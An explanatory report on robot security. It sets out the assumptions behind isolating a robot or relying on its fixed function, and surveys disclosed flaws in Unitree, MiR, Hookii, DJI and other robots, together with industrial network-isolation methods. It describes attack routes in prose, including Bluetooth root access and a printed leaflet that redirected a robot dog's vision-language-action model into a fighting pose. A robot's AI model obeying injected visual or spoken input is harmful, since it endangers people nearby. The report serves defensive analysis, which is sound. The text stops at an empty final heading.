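# Whether a robot's harmful behaviour can be confined to one network, and how hard it is to give a deployed robot a new function

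## The parts of a deployed robot and the two claims about it

A robot is a programmed machine that moves itself, or moves and positions other objects, with some autonomy, meaning that it can carry out its intended tasks using what its sensors register, without a person directing every movement. This closely follows the definition in *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the terminology standard of the International Organization for Standardization. Robots include arms bolted to factory floors, wheeled and legged machines that carry goods or inspect industrial plants, household cleaners, and humanoids, which have a torso, arms and legs arranged like a person's. Many exchange data with other computers for programming, maintenance, updates or supervision.

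People who own deployed robots, or work next to them, often rely on two beliefs. The confinement claim is that cutting a robot off from other networks keeps any harm local. The fixed-function claim is that nobody can easily make a robot built for one job do another. Each claim combines several assertions, and some may be true of a given robot while others are false. Separating these assertions requires some knowledge of the robot.

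### A command on its way through the robot

A robot's cameras, microphones, force sensors and joint gauges turn its surroundings and posture into data. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports a teardown of the G1, a humanoid with 43 degrees of freedom from the Chinese company Unitree, and traces the path of these data. They reach the application computer, a general-purpose machine that runs an ordinary operating system (Linux on the G1) and handles speech, images, task programs and communication. On the G1, the main chip shares a circuit board with the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radio, and the services for networking and software updates start before those for movement and speech. An owner who wants to take such a robot offline may have to remove something that the rest of the software relies on.

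An AI model may then interpret the request and choose a movement to carry it out. In some recent robots this is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The model can run on the robot or on a server elsewhere. Many factory arms have no AI model. Instead, a programmer writes out the task in advance, or steers the arm through it once with a teach pendant (a rugged tablet with a joystick) and stores the positions.

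The motion controller converts the goal into movements of particular joints. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues describe four levels of this work in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. The task level holds what the user specified. The action level translates it into paths, the primitive level computes the exact trajectory, and the servo level compares each joint's measured position, speed and torque with the desired values and corrects the signal to the motor. In the ABB arm they studied, a main computer handles the first three levels and a separate axis computer handles the fourth. Below these computers, motor drives supply the current, and a contactor, a heavy switch, turns the motors on and off.

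The servo loop has to be fast. In *SoK*, a review of research on humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) put the usual limit for such real-time processing at 1 to 10 milliseconds. They therefore distinguish a local loop of sensing, planning and acting, which runs on board, from slower work that a distant server can do: learning, software updates and telemetry (reports on the robot's condition). Because the local loop runs on board, a robot can keep moving after its connection fails or its owner disconnects it.

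The safety circuit runs alongside this chain. It carries out safety functions, which are protective mechanisms that should work even if the main controller fails. On the ABB arm, the circuit is a board built mostly from relays and simple electronic components, and it blocks the robot under dangerous conditions. It is wired to the emergency stop and to the dead-man switch, which an operator must keep pressed while steering the arm by hand.

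The first part outside the robot's body is the site network, the wiring and radio of the factory, hospital or home. A fleet server on this network, or reachable from it, may assign work to many robots and monitor them. Quarta and colleagues cite a car plant where all 259 robots were connected to central control and monitoring systems. The vendor cloud, beyond the site network, consists of the maker's servers for commands, updates and data. The G1 maintained persistent connections to outside servers, and its owner can also reach it from a phone app. Industrial arms sometimes carry a "service box", a router that gives the maker's technicians remote access over the internet or a mobile-phone network. Quarta and colleagues warn that if the maker has set up a private mobile network badly, all factories that use its robots can connect to one another through that network, whatever the local network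 administrators have done.

### Harm, confinement and function

Harm by a robot includes injury to people, damage to objects, disclosure of private data and loss of a service that others need. Computer science started from a shorter list, which Lampson (1971) gave in *Protection*: destroying or altering another user's data, copying it without permission, and degrading another user's service. A robot can do all of these, and its motors also let it cause physical harm.

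Isolation and confinement are easy to confuse. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines complete isolation in its glossary as a separation into compartments between which "no flow of information or control is possible". It defines confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release the data. Confinement is harder to achieve because the program does useful work with valuable data. For a robot, confinement means that harm stays inside a chosen boundary while the robot does its job. Isolation is one way to attempt this.

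*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic analysis of confinement. It imagines a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, and asks how to prevent that program from passing information to anyone but the customer. Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids the program to call any other program. He judged this "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry a message. His second rule allows calls, but the customer must also confine any called program they do not trust. A trusted supervisor then has to find and block every channel through which the program could leak data. Lampson sorted these channels into storage that someone else can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. He doubted that anyone could rigorously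 identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Robots present cases much like his. A maintenance report resembles the bill because it has to be sent and can carry more information than its reader expects. The rule about calls is harder to apply. If a robot exchanges commands with a fleet server that nobody can vouch for, the boundary must also enclose the server, and then whatever the server talks to. Once the boundary reaches the vendor's cloud, it extends beyond what the owner controls.

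Lampson also set aside the injury caused when a program fails to perform as advertised. He saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program. In his setting, such a failure was less serious than a leak, because wrong results give the customer evidence for a claim, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. With a robot, the failure can be more serious than a leak. An arm that fails to perform as advertised may break someone's wrist, and blocking every channel of communication would not prevent that.

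Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a more modest aim, the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017) reproduces the original page in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university course on computer security. On that page, Saltzer and Schroeder give limiting damage from accident or error as the main reason for the principle, so protection against intruders is only part of the case for it. A delivery robot in a hospital needs the floor plan and the lift controls, but not patient records or a password that gives access to the other delivery robots. With these restrictions the robot may still go wrong, but it can reach less when it does.

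ISO distinguishes an industrial robot from a robot system. The industrial robot consists of the arm, its controller and the means of programming it, including any communications interface. The robot system adds the end-effector (the gripper, welding gun or other tool at the tip), the equipment that the tool needs, and the task program. A robot's function is the task for which someone supplied or approved the whole system, and repurposing a deployed robot means making it perform a different task. For example, replacing a gripper and a packing program with a spray gun and a painting program creates a new robot system around the same robot.

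### What the confinement claim assumes

Harm from a robot can reach people in three ways, and a network boundary can block only one of them. A robot can do harm on the spot, as when an arm strikes a worker. It can cause harm through a network, by passing on camera images or by letting an intruder use it to reach other computers. And robots elsewhere can repeat the harm because they have the same defect, which engineers call a common-cause fault, even if no signal passes between them.

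A weakness shared by many robots can be as ordinary as a reused encryption key. Mayoral-Vilches found that one layer of the encryption on the G1's configuration files used the same key on every G1, so anyone who finds the key on one robot has it for all of them. A further layer limited the damage because it depended on identifiers of the individual machine, and he did not fully break it. Surve and colleagues describe an attack that would use both a network and the software that robots share. Someone who tampers with a maker's software build process could have the altered version delivered to whole fleets as an official update. They present this as a possibility, and knew of no major public attack on humanoids when they wrote.

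With these routes in view, the confinement claim comes apart into four premises:

1. Every channel between the robot and the outside runs through the one network that the owner has closed off.
2. The boundary of that network holds.
3. No robot outside can catch the fault, and none already shares it.
4. Whatever the robot can still do inside the boundary is tolerable.

The claim needs all four premises. A phone connection or a service box with its own mobile link makes the first premise false even if the firewall is perfect. The second premise depends on upkeep as much as design. Quarta and colleagues observe that makers originally conceived of industrial robots as isolated machines, and that owners have since exposed them to company networks and the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why such an opening can persist. A mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in, which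 normal use may never reveal, whereas a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock someone out, who then complains. The premise is even harder to meet for humanoids, which Surve and colleagues call "perimeter-less assets" because they work in hospitals, shops and other places where strangers can walk up to them.

Testing the third premise requires evidence about the robot's connections, which determine whether a fault can spread, and about what the maker shipped, which determines whether other robots already have the fault. The fourth premise is a judgement about a place and the people in it, so measuring network traffic cannot settle it.

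### What the fixed-function claim assumes

The other claim rests on three premises:

1. The robot's body and program fix its function.
2. Giving it a new skill costs much work.
3. Locks and rules stop the people who are willing to do that work.

Any one of these three barriers, if it holds, is enough to prevent a particular change, so refuting the claim for a given robot requires showing a way past all three. Whether the claim holds can also depend on the new function. No software will let a robot vacuum cleaner lift a patient, but one that has a camera may need no new parts to serve as a moving camera.

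For industrial arms, the first premise conflicts with the definition of the product. ISO requires an industrial robot to be a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) explains "reprogrammable" as designed so that users can change the programmed motions without physical alteration, and "multipurpose" as adaptable to a different application with physical alteration. *Industrial robots*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, uses the same criterion, counting equipment that owners can set to a new task in software as a robot and excluding single-purpose transfer machines. ISO's definition of a service robot, the category for cleaning, inspection and household help, has no such requirement. None of these definitions specifies how much work a change takes. An arm can be multipurpose by design and still need weeks of an engineer's time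 for each new purpose, so the second premise needs separate evidence.

### The locked room

Suppose a robot is locked alone in a room, running on its battery, with no radio or cable connection. This isolation guarantees the first two premises of the confinement claim, and no fault can leave the room. The robot can still wreck the shelves, and whether that is tolerable depends on what is on them. Isolating it also does not help a second robot of the same model in another town, which has the same error in its joint-control software and swings its arm the wrong way under the same conditions. If the maker sends a correction over the internet, the second robot receives it but the isolated one does not.

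Once the door is open, people can come within reach of the arm, and a robot with legs or wheels can leave. If someone fits a Bluetooth radio to set the robot up from a phone, the phone's mobile connection provides a path to the internet that bypasses the site network. A maintenance technician may also install an update and copy the fault records using a laptop that was at another customer's factory the day before. NECST's *Breaking… the laws of robotics*, an account by the team behind the ABB study, notes that robots are usually not exposed to the internet, but that an intruder can compromise a computer that someone will later connect to the robot.

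The robot's arm, motors and original defect stay the same throughout. Lampson remarked that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of it. Likewise, "isolated" describes the robot's situation on a particular day, and any visitor can change that situation.

The technician's visit also matters for the fixed-function claim. In the sealed room the robot keeps its function, if only because nobody can load a program, change the gripper or give it a new instruction. The technician can do all three, and must be able to, because repairs and legitimate production changes require the same access.

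## The channels through which a robot sends and receives

The confinement claim first assumes that every channel between a robot and the outside runs through the one network that the owner has closed off. Owners usually close off a network with a firewall, a device or program placed between two parts of a network. It checks each message's sender, destination and type of traffic against a list of rules, then forwards or drops the message. A firewall can filter only the messages that pass through it. If a message is encrypted, the firewall can normally detect its destination and size, but not its contents.

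Robots can exchange information with their surroundings in at least ten ways, though few models have all of them.

| Channel | Typical use | What a firewall on the site network sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wired ports | Programming, maintenance, links to other machines | Messages to other parts of the network, but none from a laptop plugged straight into the robot |
| Site Wi-Fi | Fleet commands, internet access | Messages that leave the robot's part of the network, but none between neighbours within it |
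| The robot's own access point | Control and maintenance on the spot | Nothing |
| Bluetooth | First setup, control from a phone | Nothing |
| Mobile data | Remote access, location tracking | Nothing |
| Vendor cloud | Status reports, commands, updates | Destination, volume and timing, if the robot uses the site network |
| Companion app | The owner's commands, maps, video | Only the part that crosses the site network |
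| Update media, such as a USB stick | New software, copies of fault records | Nothing |
| Speech | Spoken commands | Nothing, unless the robot forwards a recording |
| Sight | Navigation, recognising people and objects | Nothing, unless the robot forwards an image |

The firewall does not fully monitor any of these channels, so the premise can hold only for a robot that lacks most of them or whose owner has disabled them. How much this matters depends on what robots actually send and receive over the channels, which researchers have documented for several robots.

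### Wired ports, Wi-Fi and the robot's own access point

Factory arms mostly communicate over the site network, where a firewall can help only if traffic to the arm passes through it. In 2026 a researcher at the security firm Claroty found a serious flaw in the software of Universal Robots, which makes arms that work next to people. According to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*, a service that takes commands from other computers did not check them properly, so anyone who could reach it could take over the arm's controller without logging in. Company firewalls normally block access to such arms from the internet, but a compromised workstation on the same factory network could reach the arm without going through the firewall at the edge of the site.

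The attack works only if the owner has switched the service on, and a software update fixes the flaw. When the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used it. The case matters for confinement because a firewall between the factory and the internet cannot inspect traffic between two machines inside the factory.

Mobile robots often create their own Wi-Fi access point so that a technician can connect a laptop directly to the robot, bypassing the site's firewall. MiR, a Danish maker of wheeled transport robots, built fixed login details for this access point into its machines, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269* (2020), an entry in a public register of software flaws. Another entry, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), records that MiR's robots exposed their control system on every network interface, including poorly secured wireless networks and open wired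 ones. When such a robot also uses the site's Wi-Fi, it is on two networks at once, and the owner's firewall protects only one of them.

A more recent case is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, then watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published the flaw and listed no fix. An intruder would first have to get onto that Wi-Fi, so an owner depends on its password and range, both of which are independent of the site network.

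### Bluetooth setup and the companion app

A new robot does not have the password for its owner's Wi-Fi. Many makers solve this with Bluetooth, a short-range radio link that the owner's phone uses to send the robot the network's name and password. This channel has to work before the robot joins any network, so network equipment cannot monitor or control it.

Anyone within Bluetooth range of an affected Unitree robot could use its setup service to gain root access, which is full administrative control of the robot's computer. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a short paper on the G1 humanoid, reports that the service did not check its input and used the same encryption key on every unit. The flaw affected three humanoid models and two four-legged ones. Such a takeover sends nothing through the site's firewall until the intruder uses the robot to contact something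 else.

A year later, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) covered two more ways to gain root access to one version of the G1. One starts over Bluetooth and needed neither pairing nor a password. The security researcher Olivier Laflamme, who had described this attack, considers it wormable, meaning it could spread by itself from robot to robot. According to Modern Robotics, the attack also exploited Unitree's cloud, where a server would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed the server in July 2026, before Laflamme published. On 1 September it released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it.

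Many consumer robots come with a companion phone app, and the robot treats what the app sends as the owner's instructions. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2 that let Laflamme and a colleague run their own code on the robot with root access by tampering with data the app had stored on the phone. A button on the handheld controller could trigger the code. Firewall rules that let the owner's phone communicate with the robot would not stop this, because the harmful data travel over the connection those rules allow.

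### What a Unitree G1 reported every 300 seconds

Traffic to the vendor cloud crosses the site's firewall if the robot uses the site's Wi-Fi, but the short paper on the G1 shows how little an owner could learn about that traffic from the firewall. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security, and Makris and Finisterre contributed findings they had made independently. The researchers examined the robot's firmware, took apart the program that starts and supervises its 26 background services, and watched its network traffic.

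The G1 encrypts its connections to the servers that receive its reports, so a recording made at the owner's router would have been unreadable. The researchers instead captured the data inside the robot, just before encryption. They did this for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. The robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up, and it sent a status report every 300 seconds. Each report took up about 4.5 kilobytes and contained:

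- the voltages, currents, temperatures and charge of the battery
- the robot's orientation, and the torque and temperature of every joint
- a list of which services were switched on, including those for movement, voice and perception
- the load on the robot's processor, memory and storage

One server received the status reports, and the other served the software that handles updates. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe both servers as Chinese infrastructure and found that the robot neither notified its user nor asked for consent. They argue that this breaks European data protection law. The robot also kept a connection open to a third server, and this connection could carry transcripts of conversations and control messages. The robot did not verify the third server's certificate, the digital proof of its identity, so someone between the robot and the server could try to impersonate the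 server.

The evidence that the G1 sends sound and pictures to its maker is much weaker. In the abstract of his longer report on the same robot, Mayoral-Vilches lists audio, visual and spatial data among what it transmitted. But in the short paper, the researchers say their limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find microphone, camera and laser-scanner data circulating within the robot, along with software for streaming video to a cloud service, so the robot could have sent such data.

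The traffic figures do not settle the question either. The researchers measured about 1.03 megabits per second on the connection to the first server. At that rate, the connection would carry about 39 megabytes in 300 seconds, more than 8,000 times the size of one status report. A brief burst measured at its peak or other data that the capture missed could explain the difference, but the researchers do not reconcile the two numbers. Ten minutes is also long enough for only two or three reports.

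The findings about the robot's local network are firmer. The G1's internal sensor streams, including sound and video, are unencrypted, and a device on the same network segment can collect them. A compromised printer on the same Wi-Fi could therefore record a meeting through the robot, a risk that an owner who worries only about data reaching another country may overlook.

The owner can block the two main servers, because their addresses are visible to a firewall. The connections recover within seconds of an interruption, so the owner needs a permanent rule. But these servers also coordinate software updates, so a rule that stops the status reports may also stop security fixes.

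An attack could also travel over the vendor connection from the robot to its maker. To test this, the researchers ran an AI security-testing agent on the G1. The agent mapped the servers the robot could reach and tried to log in anonymously, but the servers refused. The researchers also prepared a login with the robot's own certificates but, for ethical reasons, did not try it, so they did not show that an intruder could get further.

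The researchers reported their findings to Unitree before publication, and the paper doesn't mention a reply. They also call the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which seems hard to reconcile with the flaws they describe. Their comparison table lists the robot as having no hard-coded secrets, although the text describes encryption keys that every unit shares.

### Mobile modems, phones and the maker's servers

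Some robots also have a mobile-phone connection, which bypasses the owner's network. In *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026), which has the same main title as the G1 study, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues tested three consumer products: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk) and a HOBOT window cleaner. They listed 38 flaws (9 in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner) and rated 30 of them critical or high in severity.

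The total includes two entries about data protection rules, two based on reading the exoskeleton's code without a working demonstration, and one that the researchers saw only once and could not reproduce. The main findings about the mower do not depend on these doubtful entries.

The Hookii mower sent its position every 30 seconds and other operating data every 5 seconds, all without encryption. It had also stored 456 megabytes of three-dimensional maps of the property. Besides Wi-Fi, it had a mobile modem that worked independently of the owner's network, and the researchers found no documented way for an owner to switch the modem off. Blocking the mower at the router, or never giving it the Wi-Fi password, does not block the modem. The researchers did not report how much data the mower sent over it.

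The researchers also found that every Hookii mower held the same login details for the maker's message server, which passes data and commands between the company and its machines. The server's administrator password was still the factory default. With this access, the researchers could list 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. An outside computer had stayed connected to the server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The researchers did not establish whether it belonged to the company, a contractor or an intruder.

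A retired network architect had put his mower, from another maker, Yarbo, on a separate guest network with his own filtering rules. Andreas Makris, who co-wrote the G1 study, could still find out where the mower was, and a reporter turned up at the owner's door, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. The mower has both Wi-Fi and 4G, and the article does not say which carried the location. It may have been sent over 4G, which the guest network could not filter, or equally through the guest network, in an ordinary connection to the maker that the owner's rules allowed.

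TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* reports that Makris mapped more than 11,000 Yarbo devices, all of which used the same administrator password. Yarbo first defended its remote access as a way to provide support. It later gave each device its own credentials and disabled its remote diagnostic connections, but kept some manufacturer access.

An outsider can also reach a robot through its maker's servers without touching the owner's network. In February 2026, an engineer named Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. He discovered that DJI's servers gave him access to about 6,700 vacuums around the world, including their floor plans and live video, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. The servers did not properly check which customer could use which machine, an error that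 also occurred in the cloud system behind Shark's vacuums. A firewall in an affected home would have shown the vacuum's usual connection to its maker's server. DJI said it was already working on a fix before the problem became public.

HOBOT's window cleaner communicates over Bluetooth with a phone app, which relays data to a cloud service. An owner might reasonably regard the robot as offline because it has no internet connection of its own. The service's data format has 34 fields, including the robot's position, the dimensions of the floor plan and the weekly cleaning schedule, and 18 of them are settings that the service can change. If the phone uses mobile data, none of this data crosses the home network. The robot also obeyed Bluetooth commands from any device in range, which could be up to about 70 metres according to its radio module's data sheet. The exoskeleton had the same weakness.

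Updates can also reach a robot indirectly. A firewall may detect a phone or laptop downloading a new version of the robot's software, but it cannot detect the later transfer to the robot over Bluetooth, a cable or a USB stick. The robot itself then has to check the software, but the HOBOT accepted software without a valid signature from the maker.

### How quickly an AI tool found the flaws

The AI security tool that ran on the G1 also carried out much of the March 2026 study. It received only each product's name and looked for connections and weaknesses. A human operator guided it and stepped in when tests reached the makers' servers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that assessing all three robots took about 7 hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. They conclude that attacking a robot no longer requires years of specialised training.

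The comparison calls for caution because the researchers describe the times as approximate and say that they "do not represent controlled measurements". A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours, with similar results. The abstract's claim that such findings would once have taken months also far exceeds the paper's own estimate of 33 hours. Several of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops both the AI tool and a defensive product that the paper discusses. A co-author from another security firm, writing for IOActive (2026), shares the view that AI has removed the need for expert knowledge, but his involvement in the paper means this is not an independent test.

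The flaws are easier to verify than the time it took to find them. Many are basic, such as a missing login or a password shared by all units. The researchers tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". An owner cannot count on a maker to close an open channel if the maker does not accept reports of it.

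### How common these openings are

Individual cases do not show how typical they are. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics summarises the group's first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November.

Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) involved a weakness that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 required an attacker to touch the hardware. The article does not describe the other 229, but the usual system for rating flaws has one more category, for attackers who already have some access to the device's software.

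Of the 255 recorded flaws specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network without logging in and without any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and that nobody had demonstrated such attacks for all 81.

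The 79.1% is a share of the larger total, which includes drones and AI software, so it is not the share of robot flaws that someone can exploit remotely. It is also not directly comparable with the 65.5%, which applies to a different set of records and a stricter condition. Both percentages count published flaws, not the robots that have them, so a weakness in a rare research machine counts as much as one in a popular vacuum cleaner. They also depend on what researchers choose to examine, and people who test robots may well try the radio and the cloud account before they open the casing.

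The share of fixes is probably a lower bound, since a maker can repair a flaw without announcing it. Still, it fits with Mayoral-Vilches's report from an earlier review that robot makers leave flaws open for several years on average. VicOne, which specialises in security for cars and robots, helped build the database. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral" and describes VicOne as a supporter. VicOne benefits if customers regard robots as insecure, though its involvement does not make the figures wrong.

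### Speech and images as commands

Some robots take orders in ordinary language or respond to what their cameras show. Sound and light reach the sensors through the air, and the signals travel along wires inside the body to the application computer. These inputs don't cross the site network, so a firewall can't inspect them.

If the AI model runs on a distant server, the robot has to send the recording or image across the network, usually encrypted. Decrypting it would not help a network filter much, because the filter checks for forbidden addresses, unexpected types of traffic and the patterns of known malicious software. A photograph of a poster contains none of these and is a valid image sent from the robot's camera to the usual server. Whether the poster also works as a command depends on how the AI model interprets it, so a filter could predict this only by interpreting the image in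 much the same way.

Conventional robot programs keep commands and measurements apart. If a distance sensor detects a wall 40 centimetres away, the program may stop the robot, but no reading from that sensor can add a new task. A vision-language-action model processes the instruction and the camera image in the same neural network. Training can teach the model to treat them differently, but the design does not guarantee this. Words in the image can therefore affect the robot's movements as if they were part of the instruction.

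VicOne's researchers demonstrated this effect at CYBERSEC 2026, a security conference in Taiwan. They had trained a robot dog to respond to one picture with a friendly gesture and to another with a fighting pose. When they added a printed leaflet to the friendly scene, the dog switched to the fighting pose, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report. VicOne's chief executive argued that switching off remote control does not make a robot safe if someone can manipulate its model.

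The demonstration shows that a printed leaflet could redirect this particular model. VicOne trained the model and designed the leaflet, and one performance on stage does not show how often the method works or whether it would work on another company's robot. The method does not depend on the network, however, and an air gap would not have changed what the dog's camera captured.

Speech raises the same difficulty, and the speaker does not have to be in view. The microphones may pick up a voice from a television or a phone on loudspeaker as clearly as the owner's. The G1 has two microphones that record continuously for its voice service. Whether a stranger's words have any effect depends on which commands the robot accepts by voice and whether it checks who is speaking. Either the robot or the server that interprets the speech has to do this checking.

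Even a robot that understands no language takes in signals that a network filter cannot inspect. In their paper on the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite earlier experiments on the cameras and laser scanners of automated vehicles, and others that used sound to disturb the gyroscopes that help drones keep their balance. Such interference distorts a measurement rather than delivering a command, but it may still make the machine move wrongly. To control these channels, an owner has to control who and what comes within the robot's sight and hearing, which is feasible in a fenced factory cell but much harder in a hotel lobby.

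## How security practice isolates a robot

Factories, power stations and waterworks had dangerous machines on their networks long before humanoid robots were sold. Engineers call the computers that run such machines operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT, and have developed several methods of separating the two. An owner can use the same methods to isolate a robot, but stricter methods rule out more of the robot's ordinary work.

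### Five tools, from the loosest to the strictest

The mildest measure is to give robots their own network segment, so that traffic between them and the rest of the site passes through a controlled point. How much this blocks depends on which traffic that point lets through. *OT Security Dozen Part 3*, a post on the blog of ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes automation security standards, describes manufacturers that only assign their machines to a virtual network or a different address range and consider this sufficient. Doing so limits the messages that devices broadcast to all their neighbours, but a router may still forward everything else. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks for more, at minimum a fixed list on the router or switch of the addresses and services that may communicate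 across the boundary.

Machines within the segment can still reach one another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that equipment at a zone's boundary does not reduce the risk of lateral movement inside the zone, in which an intruder moves from one compromised machine to others. The owner can also restrict individual devices, so that a sensor, for example, can communicate only with its own controller. Putting the robot on a separate segment prevents few tasks, but a phone app that searches the local network for the robot will no longer find it from the office Wi-Fi.

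An allowlist firewall blocks all traffic by default, and staff then permit the connections that the work requires. Some firewalls can also distinguish commands that read a value from commands that change it. They have to decrypt encrypted traffic to do this, and the NCSC warns that an intruder who takes over such a device can read and alter the traffic passing through it.

NCSC wants machines inside the OT network to open all connections themselves, so that outsiders scanning the internet for exposed equipment find nothing. This rule alone would not have stopped the Unitree G1's reports to its maker, because the robot opens those connections itself and the firewall then lets the replies in. NIST notes that sites differ widely in how they treat outbound traffic and suggests making the outbound rules as strict as the inbound ones. A technician who needs an unplanned remote session then has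 to wait for someone to change the rules, and so does a maker that moves its update service to a new address.

A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, removes direct connections between the robots' network and other networks. The office system leaves a file of orders on a server in the buffer, and the robots' fleet server collects it from there. ISAGCA advises against simple relays in the buffer, because they may forward an attack along with the traffic. A buffer still lets through whatever people have chosen to exchange, including a corrupted update that staff have approved. It also needs its own monitoring, because its servers are exposed to the outside and an intruder could use them to reach the robots' network. Because the buffer prevents a live link between the robot and an outside server, a humanoid whose speech or planning runs in the vendor's cloud loses those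 functions unless the owner allows an exception or the maker supplies a version that runs on site.

A one-way data link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry signals in only one direction, so a configuration mistake cannot open a return path. A diode that points outwards lets the robot send status reports and blocks all incoming commands. It does not protect privacy, because camera images can leave as easily as battery temperatures. A diode that points inwards keeps the robot's data on site but lets in updates, including malicious ones. NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees the direction of data but does not control its content. It also advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions and relying on ordinary software to handle the untrusted data that arrives. A one-way link rules out anything that needs a reply, including remote maintenance and logging in to an outside service.

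An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless data connection to other networks. It blocks all attacks that need such a connection, but it also blocks remote maintenance, central assignment of jobs, live monitoring from elsewhere and the use of any AI model that runs on a distant server. ISAGCA places its air gap around the safety systems and uses weaker boundaries for the rest of the plant. People, laptops and USB sticks still cross an air gap, as do sights and sounds. Robots with built-in radios make an air gap hard to establish. NCSC notes that an unsecured radio link inside an OT network may form part of the network's edge even if it is missing from the network diagram.

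### The IEC 62443 method

A site rarely needs the same tool everywhere. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, gives a method for deciding where each tool belongs. Separate parts address the owner, the company that integrates the equipment, and the manufacturer. Zeischke (2026), in *IEC 62443*, an article for the security trade fair it-sa, explains that the standards are divided this way because an owner cannot repair a controller that its manufacturer programmed insecurely, and the manufacturer cannot control how a customer connects it.

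Isolation begins with an inventory of every controller and field device, its firmware, its communication paths and any access for remote maintenance. Zeischke recommends compiling it by listening to existing traffic, because an active scan can crash an old controller. Listening on the site network will not reveal a robot's Bluetooth radio or mobile modem, so somebody also has to read the robot's hardware documentation or open its casing.

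The team then assesses risk by asking what would happen to people, production and the surroundings if a given machine failed or an intruder took it over. A flaw with a high severity score on an isolated workstation may matter less than a modest flaw in the machine that controls the process. Similarly, a missing password is less serious on a floor cleaner in an empty hall than on a humanoid that carries crates past people.

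The team then groups equipment with the same security needs into zones. Niedermaier (2026), in *Zone & Conduit Model*, a set of learning notes prepared with AI assistance, warns against drawing zones by vendor, equipment type or location alone. This mistake is easy to make with robots, because two robots of the same model face different dangers if one works behind a fence and the other meets visitors. Members of a zone trust one another, so putting both robots in one zone exposes the fenced robot to whatever a visitor manages to do to the other.

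Zones communicate through conduits. For each conduit, the team records the permitted protocols and addresses, the direction in which data may flow, and how each side proves its identity. Zeischke suggests asking which systems must communicate for the process to run, and excluding connections that are merely convenient.

Each zone and conduit also receives a target security level, which describes the kind of attacker it should withstand:

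- Level 1 covers accidents and careless mistakes.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, such as common malicious software.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial systems.
- Level 4 covers states and others with very large resources.

According to Niedermaier, a conduit must meet the higher of the security levels of the two zones it connects. Strict controls can slow a machine that has to respond within milliseconds, so a higher level is not always better. Zeischke puts risk assessment before zoning in one summary of the method and after it in another. Both orders make sense, because a team needs a rough idea of the dangers to draw the zone boundaries and needs those boundaries to estimate what could cross them.

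The last step compares the target with what the equipment can do. Zeischke gives the example of a zone that needs level 3 but contains a controller capable only of level 2. The owner can keep the controller and still bring the zone as a whole up to level 3 by tightening segmentation or putting a firewall in front of the controller.

This compensation is the method's main attraction for owners of old machines. It works against attacks that arrive through the conduit, but not against attacks that exploit the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots, because those bypass the firewall. The owner of such a robot has to disable the radio, keep strangers out of range or accept that the zone falls short of its target.

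### What NIST and the robot safety standard ask for

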